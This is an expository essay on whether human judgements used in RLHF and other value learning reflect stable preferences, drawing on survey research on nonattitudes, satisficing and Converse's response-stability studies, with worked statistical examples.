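# Do people hold stable preferences that AI value learning could recover?

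## What would it mean to recover a person's preferences?

Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to infer standards of good behaviour for AI systems from what people say and choose. Its most common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate an AI model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. The method suits goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as a clear explanation or a kind tone. Lambert describes preference data as a proxy signal for such goals in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

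A preference here means a person's ranking of one option over another, whether or not she has ever expressed it. Elicitation is any procedure that gets her to express it, such as a comparison, a rating or a survey question. Recovering a preference means inferring that ranking from her answer, which makes sense only if she had a ranking before anyone asked. Survey researchers and psychologists have doubted this since the 1960s, when they found people giving different answers to the same question months apart. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) extend this doubt to AI training. They argue that developers should ask whether people's judgements are preferences at all before asking how to combine them.

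### From a choice to a score

Suppose a user asks for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, an example Lambert uses in *Lecture 8* of his course. The model writes two, and an annotator, a person who judges AI outputs for training or evaluation, reads them side by side and picks one. Her screen may have a button for a tie, or it may have an eight-point scale with no midpoint, as in the early work on Anthropic's Claude, so she has to favor one poem. With either format, Lambert says, almost every developer then reduces her answer to one chosen and one rejected output. The developer uses a large number of these records to train a reward model, a network that gives any output a score, and then adjusts the language model until its outputs score higher.

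The step from choices to scores usually relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are hidden scores for the two outputs. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Training estimates the scores by searching for the values that make the recorded choices most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes this as logistic regression on score differences. Adding ten points to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so a score can be interpreted only relative to other scores.

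Each part of the formula involves an assumption. Giving every output one number rules out circular preferences. It also links the odds for different pairs. If A beats B 70 percent of the time and B beats C 70 percent of the time, A must beat C about 84 percent of the time. Because the formula subtracts one number from the other, only the gap matters, so two excellent poems produce the same odds as two dreadful ones if the gap is the same. The curve allows for noise, which increases as the gap narrows, but not for a habit such as clicking on the left. The formula also assumes that r does not vary by person or day. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists much the same assumptions and adds that real data often violate them.

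Without a label for the person, a probability of 0.7 could describe one annotator who chooses A 70 percent of the time, or a group in which 70 percent always choose A and the rest always choose B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the mix of preferences among annotators who differ; people have to rank at least three outputs to reveal it.

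The formula can also lose information about a single person's reasons. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, imagine someone who must say whether a runaway trolley should spare her mother or a thousand people, and then whether it should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag. She has strong reasons on both sides of the first choice and no reason to care about the second, but the formula reduces her reasons to a single score difference, which can be about zero in both cases.

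The formula is still useful where one output is plainly better, since most people will choose that output most of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many annotation tasks are like this. They worry about judgements of harm, neutrality or appropriateness, where the annotator may have had no view before being asked for one.

As of 2026, AI developers use those judgements at several stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports that crowd workers select preferred outputs, evaluate safety and try to break the company's models, while the company aims the later stages of training at values set out in a written constitution. People's votes are also used to rank finished models. According to Lambert, *Arena*, a company that began as a public site for comparing chatbots, reached about $100 million in annualised revenue in 2026, about eight months after it started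 selling such comparisons to businesses. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, ranked six models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to 2,696 votes from seven annotators. AI judges increasingly replace human evaluators, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that this practice also depends on the assumption that a human rating measures something stable. Flanigan and Si list projects outside chatbots that ask people to compare cases to set rules for allocating kidneys or donated food.

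### An answer as attitude plus error

Survey researchers start from an equation with the same shape:

answer = attitude + error

The attitude is what the respondent actually thinks. Measurement error is whatever part of the answer comes from the question, the scale or the occasion. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that labelling data for AI is similar enough to answering a survey that the same theory applies. In the account they borrow, a respondent understands the question, searches her memory, puts together what she finds and fits the result to the options offered. She can go wrong at any step. She may misread a word, forget a fact, sum up too hastily or find no option that fits.

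The Bradley–Terry formula applies this equation to choices. It follows if each output has a hidden score, a random error from the Gumbel distribution (which has a bell-like shape) is added to each score, and the person picks the output with the higher total. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) treats the formula as a model of someone who has true preferences and sometimes fails to report them.

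Reliability, validity and stability are different properties. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people rather than error. If attitudes in a group have a variance of 3 and errors a variance of 1, reliability is 3/4. Researchers estimate reliability by asking the same question twice. If attitudes don't change in between and the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, the correlation between the two rounds of answers equals the reliability. Validity is whether the question measures what it is meant to measure. Stability is whether the person keeps the same attitude over time, such as from one month to the next.

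An answer can be reliable without being valid. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". She will give the same ratings next week, so she would pass a reliability check, but her ratings won't tell a developer whether an output was emotionally supportive. Instructions complicate this further, because developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), who observe this in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, judge that current practice falls short of survey standards on this kind of validity.

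In the opposite case, a question asks about the right thing, but tired people answer it carelessly. Any single answer is then poor evidence, although the average may be right if the errors cancel out. Views can also be unstable even when they are reported accurately. A voter who supports a tax in March and opposes it in June may have reported her view perfectly both times. A low correlation between two rounds of a survey is therefore hard to interpret. A correlation of 0.5 could occur because a poor question measured fixed attitudes, or because people changed their minds and a perfect question recorded the change.

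### Fourteen choices out of twenty

Suppose an annotator sees the same pair of outputs twenty times, scattered among other work so that she does not just remember her last answer, and picks A fourteen times. The Bradley–Terry formula gives A a lead of 0.85 points. At least five states of mind could have produced this record.

Our annotator may have a weak but fixed preference for A, with noise on top. The formula assumes this, and there is good evidence that such noise exists. *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty* reviews findings that people choose less consistently, and usually more slowly, when two options are close in value. Psychologists also allow for lapses, which don't depend on how close the options are. *Noise in Cognition* describes them as unintended responses that occur after the real thinking is over. Our annotator would be fairly noisy. People choosing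 between gambles repeat their earlier choice about 75 to 85 percent of the time, according to *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility*, whereas only 56 percent of all possible pairs of her twenty answers agree.

She may also have no preference and answer only because the task requires it. Survey researchers call such an answer a nonattitude. Someone answering by coin toss would produce a split at least as lopsided as fourteen out of twenty, in either direction, about one time in nine, so that split may not reflect a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It is hard to identify a preference that those ratings could be noisy measurements of.

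A third possibility is that she forms a new preference each time from whatever comes to mind. On fourteen viewings she thought first about accuracy, where A is stronger, and on six about tone, where B is stronger, and she answered sincerely every time. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who rated the same neutral AI reply at 87 and at 54. The reply answered a question about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model, and it can look balanced or evasive depending on the reader's frame of mind. They concede that a steady 75 percent for A across many contexts can reasonably count as a weak preference. But the percentage depends partly on the contexts, so a developer who changes them may change it.

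Perhaps the content didn't affect her choices. If A was on the left in fourteen of the trials and she always clicked left, the record would be the same. *WorldJen* guarded against this by randomising the sides for each pair. Over thousands of votes, this stops a habit of clicking left from favouring one model, but a vote cast out of habit still doesn't reflect a preference. These explanations can also overlap, since a person who doesn't care which poem wins has no reason not to choose by position.

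Finally, she may have changed her mind. Say she chose A on the first fourteen viewings, then noticed that it got a fact wrong and chose B on the last six. Averaging all twenty choices would put A ahead, even though she now prefers B.

### What would tell them apart

The remedy depends on which account is correct. A developer can average out noise by collecting more answers, but should discard answers with no preference behind them, redesign a screen that favours one side, and use only the later answers of someone who has changed her mind. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a richer statistical model, with extra terms for annotators and items, would not replace these separate remedies, because it would still put answers with no information about values on the same scale as answers that are informative once the framing is held fixed. I think they are right about that model, but extra terms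 for position or date would help with some of the accounts if someone had collected the data to estimate them.

| Account | Same pair again within the hour | Same pair over several weeks | A further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak fixed preference with noise | She contradicts herself about 42 percent of the time | The same rate | Make B slightly worse: A's share rises a little |
| No preference | She contradicts herself about half the time | The same rate | Her answers predict nothing else she chooses |
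| Preference built anew | She mostly agrees with herself if the same reasons are still in mind | More reversals | Mention accuracy or tone beforehand: her choice follows |
| Position cue | Her choice flips when the sides swap | The same flip | Show each output equally often on each side |
| Change of mind | She agrees with herself | One lasting switch | Ask what changed, then ask again later |

To separate slips from real changes in preference, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum and his co-authors show people each choice at least twice in a short session, among filler questions and with positions balanced, and then repeat the session on other days. *Supplement to Birnbaum and Quan (2020)* states the key assumption that nobody's true preference changes within a session, so a reversal there is a slip.

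Suppose the annotator makes her twenty choices in ten sessions of two. If she chooses AA in seven sessions and BB in three, she never contradicts herself within a session, so slips explain none of the variation in her choices. If she has a fixed preference for A but slips 30 percent of the time, about four sessions in ten will be mixed, with one A and one B. Both records can contain fourteen As. An intermediate record, with six sessions of AA, two mixed and two of BB, gives an estimated slip rate of about 11 percent and a true preference for A in about 76 percent of sessions.

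Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, use simulated data to show that researchers often cannot identify the process behind people's choices from the percentages alone, but can from the pattern of answers. They also cite experiments in which people reversed their choices less often between sessions close together than between sessions far apart. A drifting preference would produce that difference, but independent noise around a fixed preference would not.

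The method's main assumption is that a person's preferences stay fixed within a session, but it tolerates some violation of this. When Birnbaum and Quan simulated people whose preferences did shift within a session, the estimates of how often each preference occurred stayed surprisingly accurate. The estimated slip rates were too high, because the method counted real shifts as slips.

More fundamentally, Birnbaum's theory assumes that a person has a coherent set of true preferences at any given moment, which is the claim in dispute. Someone who forms a view on Monday and remembers it for an hour will look just like someone who already had a settled view on Monday and changed it by Friday. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change which reasons the person is thinking about, for instance by drawing attention to accuracy in one session and to tone in another, and see whether their choices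 change to match.

Having no preference is also hard to distinguish from being torn. One test is to improve B slightly, for example by correcting a typo. A person who was exactly indifferent should then prefer B, but the change will hardly affect someone torn between two strong reasons. A simpler approach is to let people report that they cannot decide. In simulations, Flanigan and Si find that this can considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn a person's preferences. Annotators may not use the option, though. Eckman and colleagues cite an experiment in which fewer than three percent of annotators chose "don't know" when they could.

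None of these tests can be run on most AI training data. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the widely used datasets seldom record the same person judging the same output twice. A developer therefore usually has only one choice from an annotator for a given comparison, compared with twenty in this example.

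## Do people answer questions on which they have no opinion?

In 1978 the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about a law that did not exist. Their question, quoted in Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion*, began "Some people say that the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed" and asked whether they agreed or disagreed. About a third took a side. Bishop called their answers "pseudo-opinions" and, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019), thought they showed the effect of social pressure on polls.

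Because the Public Affairs Act was fictitious, nobody had thought about it before the interview, and every opinion on it was a nonattitude. When someone says she favours a real tax, her answer alone can't show whether she had thought about it before the interviewer called.

Later surveys repeated the result, though the share of people who answered varied a good deal. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of this literature, reports that when Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample of Americans about two real bills so obscure that almost nobody could have heard of them, between 26 and 31 percent gave an opinion. In a YouGov poll of the British public, 9 percent wanted to repeal the fictitious Public Affairs Act and 9 percent wanted to keep it (Jones, *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*). In March 2014, during the crisis over Crimea, HuffPost and YouGov asked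 1,000 American adults about an equally fictitious "Ukraine Administrative Adjustment Act of 2005", and 24 percent took a side. The highest figure, 43 percent, comes from a 1995 *Washington Post* survey that revived Bishop's act but told people that President Clinton wanted to repeal it.

These surveys differ in country, wording and method, so their figures don't form a trend. In most of them, a majority of respondents declined to answer. We can't infer from them what share of answers about real issues are nonattitudes. More people will have thought about a real issue, but a familiar name may also make it easier to answer without having thought about it.

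Studies of what respondents know come closer to ordinary polling. In a Gallup survey that Smith describes, 96 percent of Americans had an opinion on how important it was to balance the federal budget. A quarter did not know whether the budget was balanced at the time, 8 percent wrongly thought it was, and only 3 percent knew the approximate size of the deficit. In an earlier study in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, 14 to 47 percent of the people who could not define a term in a question still gave an opinion on the question, depending on which one it was.

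However, a person who doesn't know the facts may still have a real opinion. In Smith's example, a free-market conservative can oppose raising the minimum wage without knowing the current rate, because he opposes any minimum wage. But if a conservative doesn't know what "minimum wage" means and objects only because "increase" sounds like more government, his answer expresses an attitude to government and not to the minimum wage.

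### Offering "don't know"

Most of these surveys let people decline to answer, but often the question didn't mention that option. Schuman and Presser found that when the question did mention it, the share of people choosing "don't know" typically rose by 20 to 25 percentage points. An experiment in the 1978 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults, found a similar effect when people were asked to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. The share who said they didn't know was 4.7 percent without a "don't know" option and 22.4 percent with one. So about 18 percent of people would place themselves on the scale if the question didn't include a "don't know" option, but would decline if it did.

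Offering a no-opinion option also changes who answers. On ordinary political questions, less educated people say "don't know" more often than educated people, but on obscure or invented laws they are more likely to give an opinion. Smith reports in *Educated Don't Knows* that this second gap disappears when the question adds "or do you not have an opinion on that issue?" He suspects that less educated people feel more pressure to hide ignorance of something they take to be real, and that an explicit option relieves it.

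A "don't know" option may not cleanly separate people who have opinions from people who don't, because many who choose it have thought about the issue and feel torn. In a national survey on wind energy, interviewers recorded whether each "don't know" came from someone with no opinion or someone who could not decide, and 45 percent came from people who were undecided. Smith estimates from the American election studies of 1956 and 1960 that ambivalent people account for between a third and a half of those who took no side.

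The other reason is that offering a "don't know" option did not make the remaining answers more reliable in the studies that Krosnick (1999) reviews in *Survey Research*. It should have, if the option drew off the empty answers. It also generally did not strengthen the associations between answers to different questions. When researchers pressed people who had chosen "no opinion" to give one anyway, their answers were valid and predicted other things about them. Whether a person chooses "no opinion" on a given question also varies a fair amount at random.

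Of the additional people behind the rise from 4.7 to 22.4 percent, some had no opinion, some were torn, and some had a view but avoided the effort of giving it, so the rise is not a count of nonattitudes.

### Answering with little effort

Krosnick calls this last kind of behaviour satisficing, a term he borrows from the economist Herbert Simon. It means settling for an acceptable answer when a better one would take more work. Respondents are optimizing when they go thoroughly through all four steps described earlier, from understanding the question to choosing an option.

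In weak satisficing, a respondent goes through every step of answering but cuts each one short. She may consider the first two options on a list, find the second acceptable and stop reading. In strong satisficing, she skips searching her memory and forming a judgement. She reads just enough of the question to see what would pass for a reasonable answer, then picks the middle of the scale, the status quo, "agree", or anything at all, so her answer isn't based on what she thinks about the subject.

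Krosnick expects more satisficing when a question is hard, when respondents find this kind of thinking difficult, and when they have little motivation to do it well. Much of the evidence fits. People answer "no opinion" more often towards the end of a questionnaire, when they are tired, and less often when the survey has a prestigious sponsor. They also agree with statements more often when they are tired. Across seven studies, an average of 22 percent of people agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10 percent disagreed with both. When researchers ask people to guess which answers an experimenter has in mind, without giving them any questions, they guess "agree" much more often than "disagree".

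One set of results does not fit the explanation that low motivation causes people to agree with whatever they read. If that were true, the habit should be stronger among people who care little about the topic or are unsure of their opinions, but Krosnick acknowledges that it is not.

Satisficing and having no opinion are separate conditions, although either can lead to the same answer. A person with firm views on housing may tick "agree" because it is the sixtieth question and she wants to go home. A shorter questionnaire would help her, but not someone who has never thought about housing, however alert and willing he is. A "no opinion" button might help him but tempt her to skip questions she could answer, which would explain why adding one does not make the remaining answers more reliable. A tie button on an annotator's screen involves the same trade-off.

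### A reasonable guess

Many of the people who answered Bishop's question may have been trying hard, though the term "satisficing" makes them sound lazy. Smith distinguishes people who honestly confused the invented law with a real one, people who worked out what it was probably about, and people who understood nothing and picked an answer to avoid admitting it. He judges that confusion with a real law is rare and that many answers come from guessing what the invented law was about.

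One of the obscure bills Schuman and Presser asked about was the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. Many people seem to have supported it because they favoured programmes to curb inflation and assumed the act was one. Their assumption was wrong, but their support followed logically from it. In *Fictitious issues revisited*, a British study of the same problem, Sturgis and Smith (2010) find that people look for the likely meaning of the question and then answer it based on their party loyalties and the political arguments of the day, rather than flipping a "mental coin".

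They also found that people who knew more about politics were somewhat less likely to give an opinion on a nonexistent policy, but people who described themselves as interested in politics were more likely to. The effect of interest was greater when the interviewer asked about it first. People who have just said they follow politics may feel that they ought to have a view.

YouGov's British survey shows how much a single clue can do. It asked one group the plain question, told a second that some Conservative politicians wanted to repeal the act, and told a third that some Labour politicians did. Jones gives the answers of Labour voters:

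| What the question mentioned | For repeal | Against repeal |
|---|---|---|
| No party | 12% | 11% |
| Conservative politicians for repeal | 10% | 24% |
| Labour politicians for repeal | 19% | 4% |

The groups are small, as Jones warns, but Conservative voters moved in a similar way. So did Americans in 1995, when Democrats sided with Clinton on repeal and Republicans did not. The first row looks like coin tosses, but the other two rows do not, because people now had something to reason from.

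The guessing account gives good reason to think that these answers contain some information. A Labour voter who opposes a Conservative plan she has never heard of is expressing a real loyalty, and she may well be right that she would dislike the details. But her answer is not evidence of an opinion about the act, because the act does not exist. A researcher who treats it as one will conclude that a quarter of Labour voters want to keep the law, when they have only expressed distrust of the Conservatives.

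A nonattitude need not be random. Smith points out that someone who guesses from a general outlook will probably guess the same way next time, and that her answer will correlate with her other answers. She would seem to have held a steady opinion all along, so repeating the question can expose only people whose answers have no steady source.

### The same people, two and four years later

The most influential study of repeated questions, Philip Converse's *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), predates all of these experiments on invented laws. Converse used interviews that the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center had conducted with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960, often with identical questions. He argued that large parts of the electorate had no meaningful beliefs about issues that politicians had fought over for years.

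On a typical policy question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. People changed sides even though the interviewers began by saying that they did not expect everyone to have an opinion on everything, and asked whether each person had an opinion before asking what it was.

People's party identification in 1958 and 1960 correlated much more strongly than their answers to even the most stable policy question did. Converse found this ironic because a party is in theory a means of carrying out policies, and people should hold on to their ends more firmly than their means. Among the policy questions, answers about school desegregation were the most stable, answers about jobs were also relatively stable, and answers about foreign aid were less so. He concluded that answers become less stable as questions move away from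 the groups and concerns that people recognise in daily life.

A second panel, from 1972 to 1976, showed nearly the same contrast between party and policy, which suggests that the earlier result was not just due to the 1950s being an unusually quiet decade in American politics. Converse and his co-author had not expected the contrast to persist, since party loyalties had weakened in the meantime and other research suggested that people's views on issues had firmed up.

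He also suggested that about eighteen in twenty members of Congress would take the same position after two years. He inferred the figure from their votes, not from repeated interviews, and Smith considers this part of his case weak.

There are two good reasons to think that people changing their minds was not the main explanation for their different answers. First, overall support for each policy hardly moved, so about as many people would have had to change their minds in one direction as in the other. Second, if opinions change gradually, a recent answer should predict a person's current position better than an old one. For example, if the correlation over two years is 0.4, and people's positions in 1960 depend only on their positions in 1958, the correlation over four years should be 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. But Converse found that people's answers from 1956 predicted their answers in 1960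 as well as their answers from 1958 did.

### The black-and-white model

Converse looked for a process that could produce this flat pattern. No single process of change shared by everyone could, but two mixtures could. He dismissed as absurd the one in which some people deliberately switched sides at every interview. The other divides the public into people who hold a fixed opinion and always report it, and people who answer at random every time. He called it the "black and white" model because nobody in it leans weakly to one side or is persuaded. Under this model the time between interviews makes no difference, because the first group never changes and the second group's answers are unrelated from one interview to the next.

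An example, which is not Converse's own calculation, shows how anyone could test such a model. Suppose 1,000 people divide evenly on an issue, and 30 percent have fixed opinions while the other 70 percent toss a coin at each interview. Half of the coin-tossers will give the same answer in two interviews.

| | Same side twice | Changed sides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed opinion | 300 | 0 | 300 |
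| Random | 350 | 350 | 700 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

So 65 percent of people, or thirteen in twenty, give the same answer twice. Yet only 300 of those 650 people, about 46 percent, have a fixed opinion. Half of the 350 who repeated their answer by chance will do so again in a third interview, leaving 175 of them alongside the 300 with real opinions. More than a third of the people who give the same answer three times therefore have no opinion. We can use the model to estimate how many such people there are, but not to identify them.

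It does make a sharp prediction about the third interview. Everyone who changed sides between the first two must be a coin-tosser, so their second and third answers should have zero correlation. Among those who didn't change sides, in the illustration, 46 percent will repeat their answer for certain and the rest will toss a coin, which makes the correlation 0.46. A model of gradual persuasion gives no reason to expect a correlation of exactly zero among the changers, because some of them would have been persuaded by 1958 and kept their new view in 1960.

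Converse first tried the test on a question about whether the government should leave "things like electric power and housing" to private business. He picked it because it seemed the most likely to fit. It was abstract and remote from most people's lives, so many would have no view, while those who understood it would probably have a firm ideological position. Little had happened between 1956 and 1960 to change their minds. Answers to this question were also the least stable of all, with a correlation of only .24 between 1956 and 1958.

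From that figure and the model, he calculated that the correlation between 1958 and 1960 should be .00 for people who had changed sides and .47 for people who had not. The actual values were .004 and .49. (The illustration above is too simple to reproduce his numbers. With an overall correlation of .24 it would predict .39 for the second group.)

This result is impressive because the model could easily have failed, yet it came within .02 of both predicted values. But it is the best result from eight policy questions, and it comes from the one Converse thought most favourable. The other seven fitted less well. On one of them the correlations were equivalent to .07 and .35, where the model required .00 and .47, and Converse doubted that any of the seven would pass a formal statistical test. He attributed the discrepancies to a small "third force" of people who had sincerely changed their minds,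 but admitted that he could not prove this. Once a model includes people who change, many different mixtures can fit the same data. Almost four decades later, *An Extension and Test of Converse's "Black-and-White" Model of Response Stability* (Hill, 2001) added such a group to the model, which made it possible to estimate the size of all three groups.

Even on the power-and-housing question, the fit shows only that some people's answers behaved like coin tosses. People with no opinion would answer this way, but so would people who cared about the question and were pulled equally in both directions. Converse thought the second explanation far-fetched, because the question would have had to leave one part of the public in no doubt and the rest in perfect balance, with nobody leaning 60 or 80 percent towards one side. He conceded that on the other questions, the data are compatible with people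 spread across the whole range from perfect balance to no doubt. Agerberg and Christensen take up that possibility in *Beyond Black and White*, arguing that people are naturally unsure what they think about some issues, so their answers will vary without any lack of competence on their part.

Smith also thinks that people fall along a continuum from having no attitude, through loose and changeable ones, to settled opinions, rather than dividing neatly. Converse's own descriptions of a nonattitude range from "no belief at all" to "hastily fabricated affective judgments". Someone who understands the question, forms a view on the spot and answers sincerely would fit only the second description.

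The instability varied across the public. Converse used the open-ended parts of the interviews to identify people who had raised a particular controversy, such as the treatment of Black Americans, without prompting. Their answers to the standard question on that subject were much more stable than other people's, and nearly as stable as party loyalty. He took this as evidence that the questions worked well enough for people who cared about the subject. His critics replied that vague questions could make even settled attitudes look unstable.

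## Is the instability in the person or in the question?

Converse got his best result on a vague question, the one about leaving "things like electric power and housing" to private business. Someone could firmly believe both that the government should build dams and that it should not build houses. If she thinks of dams when asked in 1956 and of houses when asked in 1958, her answer will change even though her opinions have not.

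Converse's critics argued that much of the instability might be like this. Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, went back to the same three interviews and rejected the claim that only 20 to 30 percent of Americans have true attitudes. Under their definition, a person with an attitude can still vary somewhat in her answers, so a changed answer does not show that she never had one. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, modeled answers as varying because questions and response categories are vague. He estimated how much error this produced and concluded that it explained nearly all the inconsistency Converse had found. Zaller and Feldman (1992) place Robert Erikson, who wrote in 1979, in the same camp, which holds that people have stable "true attitudes" and that measurement error makes their answers fluctuate.

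Converse had accepted part of this complaint in advance. He admitted that the power-and-housing question did not make clear whether government or business would gain from either arrangement. He also knew that politically sophisticated people are uncomfortable with questions simple enough for the general public, because they want to qualify their answers. He therefore asked a separate sample of the political elite a more specific question, about federal funds for public housing.

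But Converse did not think that better wording would make the public's answers stable. Politicians were fighting over these same issues, so people who struggled with the questions were probably struggling with the debate as well. He also argued that a question's reliability depends partly on who is answering it. The same wording may measure one person's opinion perfectly and her neighbour's not at all.

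### Separating error from change

The critics' case relies on a formula:

observed correlation over time = reliability × true stability

Nobody can directly observe true stability, which is the correlation between people's real attitudes at two interviews. The formula holds if the question is equally reliable both times and the errors in people's answers are unrelated to each other and to the attitudes. Two interviews give only the observed correlation, so they cannot separate error from real change, as Zaller and Feldman note.

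A third interview helps because change accumulates and error does not. Between the first and third interviews people have had two periods in which to change, but the comparison still involves only two answers, each with its own error. Let R be the reliability, s₁₂ the stability from the first interview to the second, and s₂₃ the stability from the second to the third. If people's third attitude depends on their second and not on anything earlier, then:

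r₁₂ = R × s₁₂

r₂₃ = R × s₂₃

r₁₃ = R × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third gives R. Dividing the third by the second gives s₁₂. Here are three invented cases in which successive interviews always correlate at .40:

| First and second | Second and third | First and third | Reliability | Stability over one period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .40 | .40 | .16 | 1.00 | .40 |
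| .40 | .40 | .32 | .50 | .80 |
| .40 | .40 | .40 | .40 | 1.00 |

The last row is the flat pattern that Converse found, in which an old answer predicts as well as a recent one. By this method, his own interviews show that attitudes hardly change. Converse also thought that very few people had really changed their minds. According to Zaller and Feldman, panels with three and five interviews also strongly suggest that almost all response instability is random. Converse and his critics disagreed about the source of the randomness. The critics attributed it to poor measurement of stable opinions, while Converse thought a large number of people had no opinion to measure.

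The method also has a practical weakness. Kustov, Laaker and Reller (2020), in *The Stability of Immigration Attitudes*, point out that asking one question in three interviews provides just enough data to estimate the unknowns, and none to check the assumptions. Answers may become more reliable as people get used to a question. People may also misread a phrase the same way each time, in which case the method will count part of their error as a steady attitude.

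### Why three interviews could not settle it

In the imaginary public described earlier, 30 percent of people have fixed opinions and 70 percent toss a coin at each interview. Answers from any two interviews correlate at .30. An analyst using the formula would find a reliability of .30 and a stability of 1.00, and might conclude that attitudes are perfectly steady in a public where most people have none. Reliability describes the whole group, so it can be .30 either because everyone answers with a lot of error or because a minority answers with no error and the rest answer at random.

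Converse's own test compared people who changed sides between the first two interviews with people who did not. It looks as though it should catch this mistake, but a short calculation shows that it may not. (The calculation is a new illustration and does not come from Converse or his critics.)

In a second hypothetical public, half the people always lean towards yes and half always lean towards no, and nobody tosses a coin. At each interview, everyone has the same probability, p, of giving the answer they lean towards, and otherwise gives the opposite answer. Two answers from the same person match with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals .65, the figure in the first public, when p is about .77.

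If both publics are interviewed three times, 47.5 percent of people in each give the same answer every time (in the second public, this share is p³ + (1 − p)³). Each of the six mixed sequences, such as yes-yes-no, has a probability of 8.75 percent in both publics. The two sets of records are therefore statistically identical, so no analysis of them can reveal which public produced them. In both, the correlation between the second and third answers is zero among people who changed sides between the first two interviews and .46 among people who did not.

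People with steady leanings can also produce the zero that seemed to be the mark of random answering. Someone with a steady lean who answers yes and then no has answered once with her lean and once against it, and she was equally likely to do so in the other order. The people who went from yes to no are therefore the same mixture of leanings as the people who went from no to yes. Both groups will divide in the same way at the third interview, so their second answer doesn't help predict their third. This holds for any combination of strong, weak and absent leanings, even on a lopsided issue, provided that nobody's lean changes and the errors are independent. Converse's .004 is good evidence that few of the people who switched had been persuaded, but not that they had no opinion.

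The example shows that a public in which everyone has an opinion can pass this kind of test. The match among people who did not change sides is less general, because it depends on an even split. The example does not reproduce the .47 that Converse predicted for his real question, so it cannot show that a 77 percent lean would fit his data.

A fourth interview separates the two publics:

| Answers over four interviews | 30% fixed, 70% random | Everyone voices a lean 77% of the time |
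|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 38.75% | 36.1% |
| Three one way, one the other | 35.0% | 45.5% |
| Two each way | 26.25% | 18.4% |

The figures in the first row differ by less than three percentage points, a gap that sampling error could easily hide in a survey of 1,000 people. The other rows are more useful because a steady lean produces many people with one answer out of four that differs from the rest, while coin-tossing produces more two-two splits.

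Researchers have since analysed panels with four interviews. *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019) cites work by Jennifer Hill and Hanspeter Kriesi that modelled such data as coming from a mixture of different kinds of respondent. The results fit Converse's account better than the measurement-error account. This test is more informative than the original three-wave one, though the results of a mixture model still depend on which kinds of respondent the researcher allows for.

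Converse dismissed the idea of a public split between the certain and the perfectly torn, and in the same note he added that people with intermediate leanings "are simply not necessary to account for the data". That may be true, but the certain people and the coin-tossers in the example are not necessary either, because a public in which everyone has the same intermediate lean gives the same three-wave record. His charge of absurdity also assumes that the public divides into perfectly stable and perfectly random people, and the second public in the example has no such division that needs explaining.

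The same note suggests a better test. If people are torn, making a statement slightly easier or harder to agree with should tip them to one side, and their answers should begin to correlate over time, whereas people with no opinion should go on answering at random. Converse expected random answers to any version of the power-and-housing question that politicians might plausibly debate, but he offered this as an assumption.

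### Averaging many questions

In 2008 the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged each person's answers to many questions on the same broad subject and compared the averages over time. One of their scales combined 25 economic questions from the American National Election Study (ANES), which had interviewed the same people in 1992 and 1996. The averages were much more stable than the answers to single questions. The researchers concluded that stable policy opinions are widespread, at least within broad "issue domains". The correlation between people's scores over time differed by only about .15 between those with high and low political knowledge, so the stability did not seem to be limited to a small informed minority.

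The reasoning goes back to a standard result in test theory, the Spearman–Brown formula. If one question has reliability R, the average of k similar questions has reliability

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Suppose R is .40 and the variance of a single answer is 1, with .4 coming from real differences between people and .6 from error. If we add up ten answers, each person's attitude is the same in all of them, so its contribution to the total is ten times as large and the variance it contributes is a hundred times as large, or 40. The errors are unrelated and partly cancel, so their variance is only ten times as large, or 6. The reliability of the total is therefore 40/46, or about .87, and the average of the ten answers has the same reliability. Four questions would give .73 and twenty-five would give .94, so most of the gain comes from the first few questions.

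If error were the only problem and all the questions measured one unchanging attitude, the correlation over time should rise along this curve as the number of questions grows. Freeder and colleagues recalculated the results for the 25 economic questions, dividing people into fifths by general political knowledge. The table compares their correlations with the values the Spearman–Brown formula gives from their single-question figures.

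| | One question | Ten questions | Twenty-five questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informed fifth: observed | .22 | .42 | .52 |
| Least informed fifth: by the formula | .22 | .74 | .88 |
| Most informed fifth: observed | .49 | .80 | .86 |
| Most informed fifth: by the formula | .49 | .91 | .96 |

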